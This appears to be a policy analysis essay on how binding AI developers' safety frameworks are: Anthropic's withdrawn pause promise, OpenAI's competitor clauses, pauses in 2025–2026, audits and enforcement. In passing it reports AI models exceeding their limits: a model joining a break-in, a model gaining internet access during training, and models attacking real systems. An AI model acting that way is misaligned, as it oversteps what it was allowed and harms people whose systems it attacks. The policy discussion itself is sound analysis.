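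A similar phrase mattered in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of models at the High level in cyberattacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached that level and took part in the break-in. OpenAI could reasonably say that it was testing the model, not deploying it. A critic could reply that agents running for days on the company's own network pose the same danger whatever the activity is called. The critic has the better argument about the rule's purpose, but the text doesn't settle the question, so OpenAI decides whether the requirement applied.

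### Why Anthropic withdrew its promise

The hardest dispute about wording is over a fairly clear promise in Anthropic's first policy. The company would have to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to comply with the safety rules, according to *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The rule applied regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026.

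Anthropic's main reason was its worry that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It also said it could no longer specify in advance which tests and safeguards a more capable model would need.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, returned to the subject on 21 October 2026 in a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had listed the new policy among nine reasons to doubt the company. According to thezvi, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He spent more of his reply on nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost, including filters on biology so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026)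 reports that he argued a company can raise standards across the industry by example, but only if it is at the frontier.

The nine decisions are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes accepts losses for safety. They don't replace the promise, which was meant to let outsiders know what the company would do when the loss was largest.

Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, makes the critics' case in detail. He calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He argues that the old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic, or at least forced it to admit when it hadn't done what it had agreed to. Now, he says, the company promises a strong argument for safety and decides for itself whether the argument is strong. He also complains that nothing in the policy blocks a release, and that Anthropic no longer has to stay able to pause.

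The complaint about releases is slightly overstated, since relevant releases need the Responsible Scaling Officer's approval. But the policy does not specify any test result that would require the officer to refuse.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is a better reason for adding an exception to its promise to pause than for dropping the promise. The company could have promised to pause unless a competitor was about to release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards. Instead, apart from a promise to keep up with competitors if all of them are demonstrably safe, the new policy requires Anthropic to delay only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. Companies rarely know much about their competitors' unreleased models, so the evidence will usually be unclear. In that case, the new policy lets Anthropic go ahead, whereas a promise with an exception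 would have required it to pause.

### Whether a promise binds if its maker can rewrite it

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal post that the company could always revise its policy. Earlier versions stated that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He acknowledged that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that the old text read as an unconditional promise, and that Anthropic could have written the condition into the rule if it had meant a conditional one.

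Anthropic's policy does not firmly bind the company, because its board can change the policy at any time. The company doesn't have to publish the new version until the day it takes effect, so it could weaken a rule and release a model on the same day.

In May 2025, Anthropic amended its stricter security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders, and it applied the standard for the first time later that month. Its stated reason was that the weapons risk came mostly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, not from the few employees able to steal a model. That reason is sensible, but a company that couldn't meet the old standard in time would have made the same change.

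A promise of this kind still has some force, because a company that withdraws it loses trust. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that the change made later cooperation between companies and governments harder. To use invented figures, if withdrawing a promise costs a company $2 billion in lost trust, the company will keep it when a pause costs $500 million and rewrite it when a pause costs $10 billion. The promise therefore holds only when pausing is less expensive than withdrawing it. Unfortunately, the most dangerous models are likely to be among the most valuable, and so among the most expensive to pause.

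A company can strengthen its promise by giving someone else control over changes to it. Anthropic could let the Trust veto any amendment that weakens a rule, instead of only consulting it. It could also publish such amendments 90 days before they take effect, so that it couldn't change a rule to suit a model that was ready for release. A commenter discussing Anthropic's essay *When AI Builds Itself* suggested selling investors the right to sue if the company breaches or changes its policy within five years. The idea is sound because investors could enforce the contract, although the suggested price of $100 billion was hardly serious.

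### Clauses about competitors

Several frameworks make a company's safeguards depend on what other companies do. OpenAI's framework allows it to lower its safeguards in a domain if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a model with the same dangerous ability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also find that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

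These conditions are stricter than they might have been, but they can still let standards fall together. In an invented example, people make 1,000 attempts a year to misuse AI models, spread equally over four companies. Three of the companies stop 99 percent of attempts and the fourth stops half, so about 133 attempts succeed. The three careful companies then reduce their protection to 60 percent, which is still better than the fourth. Now 425 attempts succeed:

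3 × 250 × 0.4 + 250 × 0.5 = 425

This would break OpenAI's first condition. But if attackers all choose the weakest model, all 1,000 attempts go to the fourth company and 500 succeed, whatever the other three do. Each of those three could then say that lowering its safeguards adds nothing to the risk. Whether lower safeguards add risk depends on how readily attackers change models. Nobody knows this well, and each company makes its own estimate. OpenAI's clause also doesn't specify when OpenAI must restore its original protection if the fourth company improves.

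Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three conditions don't apply to that judgement, so a careless competitor could lower the standard without OpenAI announcing anything.

Besides its rule for when it has a clear lead, Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall level of safety if *all* those with highly capable models can show that they are containing catastrophic risk, and to delay its own models until it does. If even one of them can't show this, the promise doesn't apply. Another clause could raise standards, because it commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor adopts at a reasonable cost, though Anthropic won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

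Suppose two careful companies are a month apart in development, both follow Anthropic's rules, and neither can yet show that it contains the risk. The rules don't require either company to delay, because neither has a clear lead or a safer competitor to match. Both could therefore continue development even though they would prefer to wait and no competitor is reckless.

A law could solve this problem because it would apply to both. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that the US government be able to block training or deployment when a model's abilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. This is close to what Anthropic used to promise on its own. He also argued that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

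One of his proposals is a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait, which shows how much less a company will do without a legal requirement.

### Pauses and releases in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card). xAI had only a draft framework then, so the omission broke industry custom more than any final rule of its own. It finished the framework that August. The framework's numerical limits apply to how a model behaves, and it sets no thresholds for dangerous abilities such as expertise with viruses. A model could therefore become far more capable in biology without exceeding any of xAI's limits. Since January 2026, SB 53 has legally required large developers to report on each new model, which was previously only a custom.

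OpenAI kept closer to its written rules in August 2026, when it paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements after finding that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. It also paused some training that month. Its framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that have reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. The company therefore did roughly what its text required, though "cannot rule out" is a little weaker than a forecast, and a less cautious company might have carried on.

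A stricter requirement applied from 1 September, when OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can't use the framework to check whether it met this condition, because the 2025 version describes safeguards in detail only for the High level. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still working on the revision when Astra reached that level.

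Later that month, OpenAI halted work on its most capable models after one of them got limited internet access during training. The framework requires the company to review safeguards when it has reasonable evidence that they aren't working. It doesn't require a pause during the review, so OpenAI probably did more than the text required, unless it had concluded that its safeguards no longer met the Critical standard.

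On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. The framework required OpenAI to hold the newer model back if it was at least as capable as Astra and its safeguards were inadequate. But leadership judges whether safeguards are adequate, so it could have approved them and continued the rollout without openly breaking a rule.

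Anthropic took precautions that its policy did not require. It had its first Mythos-class models in February but offered them only to a limited group of partners, for cyber defence, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks and made the models generally available. The policy it adopted on 24 February has no threshold for cyberattacks, so most of this delay was Anthropic's choice. The company also chose to pause some testing and training that summer after its models had attacked real systems, though the policy has no rule requiring a pause after such an incident.

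In November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. The company had already announced meeting its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, so its rule about a clear lead might have applied. But WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei said American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim clear evidence of a lead. After that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Google and Meta, it could hardly have had strong evidence that all its competitors contained the risk, either. The delay therefore seems to have been voluntary too.

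Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also describes halting AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. In both cases, Anthropic itself judges whether the condition is met. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that even the standard Anthropic sets for others is "woefully inadequate".

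These pauses show that companies sometimes do more than their frameworks require, which is reassuring about the people now in charge. But a company that pauses voluntarily can also resume without explaining why. If its framework had required the pause, the company would at least have to show that it had met the conditions for resuming.

### Enforcement so far

Neither California's Attorney General nor the EU's AI Office appears to have brought a public case against a developer under these rules. Both gained their enforcement powers only in 2026.

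An early case in California might have to settle which of OpenAI's two framework documents counts legally. The state can penalise a developer for not following its framework, and OpenAI wrote in its newer document, produced for legal compliance, that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices". The Attorney General could argue that a breach of either one is a breach of the framework. OpenAI could reply, as it said when it published the newer document, that the older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. OpenAI's argument seems stronger, because penalising it for breaching the more ambitious document would encourage every developer to make such documents less ambitious.

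Rules about who decides may be the easiest to enforce. Suppose a developer's legal framework requires a safety officer's written approval before each release, and the company releases a model on Monday but the officer signs on Wednesday. The state could prove the breach with just those two dates. Proving that a company failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk would require experts, confidential test results and a judge willing to choose between the experts.

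### Change logs, audits and reports from staff

Anthropic publishes most revisions of its framework with the changes marked. After version 3.0 appeared, some readers pointed out two unclear passages, which the company rewrote in April 2026.

The log also records when the company weakens a check, including a change that few outsiders would otherwise have noticed. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share complete Risk Reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees, and gives most others a version with a few parts removed. It explained that some information was too sensitive for a growing company to circulate so widely. That is reasonable, but 200 people will be a smaller share of the staff as the company grows.

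An audit can check whether the company follows the current version of its policy, which a log can't show. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers the policy's main procedures but not the quality of decisions. Besides the round of tests that finished three days late, Anthropic's review of its own first year found that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping its best answer. An auditor checking procedures would easily catch the missed deadline. The weak tests were more serious, because they could have made a dangerous model look safe, but the auditor would catch them only if the policy specified the techniques.

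Employees may know about problems that no auditor looked for. At OpenAI, any employee can report a possible breach of the framework and can ask for a summary of a model's test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports, sends its board a quarterly summary, and offers at least one recipient who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, a board member can receive it. Anthropic also promises not to stop anyone from raising safety concerns through non-disparagement agreements, which forbid people to criticise a former employer. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who noticed that a filter was off might not be protected.

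Employee reporting channels work best when the framework is specific. If a policy requires monitoring of all internal use, an employee who finds an unmonitored system can report a breach, and the company has to investigate. If the policy says only that the company may consider monitoring, the same employee can raise a concern but can't report a breach. Managers may still listen, as OpenAI did when its researchers objected to GPT-6.1 Astra, but the policy doesn't require them to.
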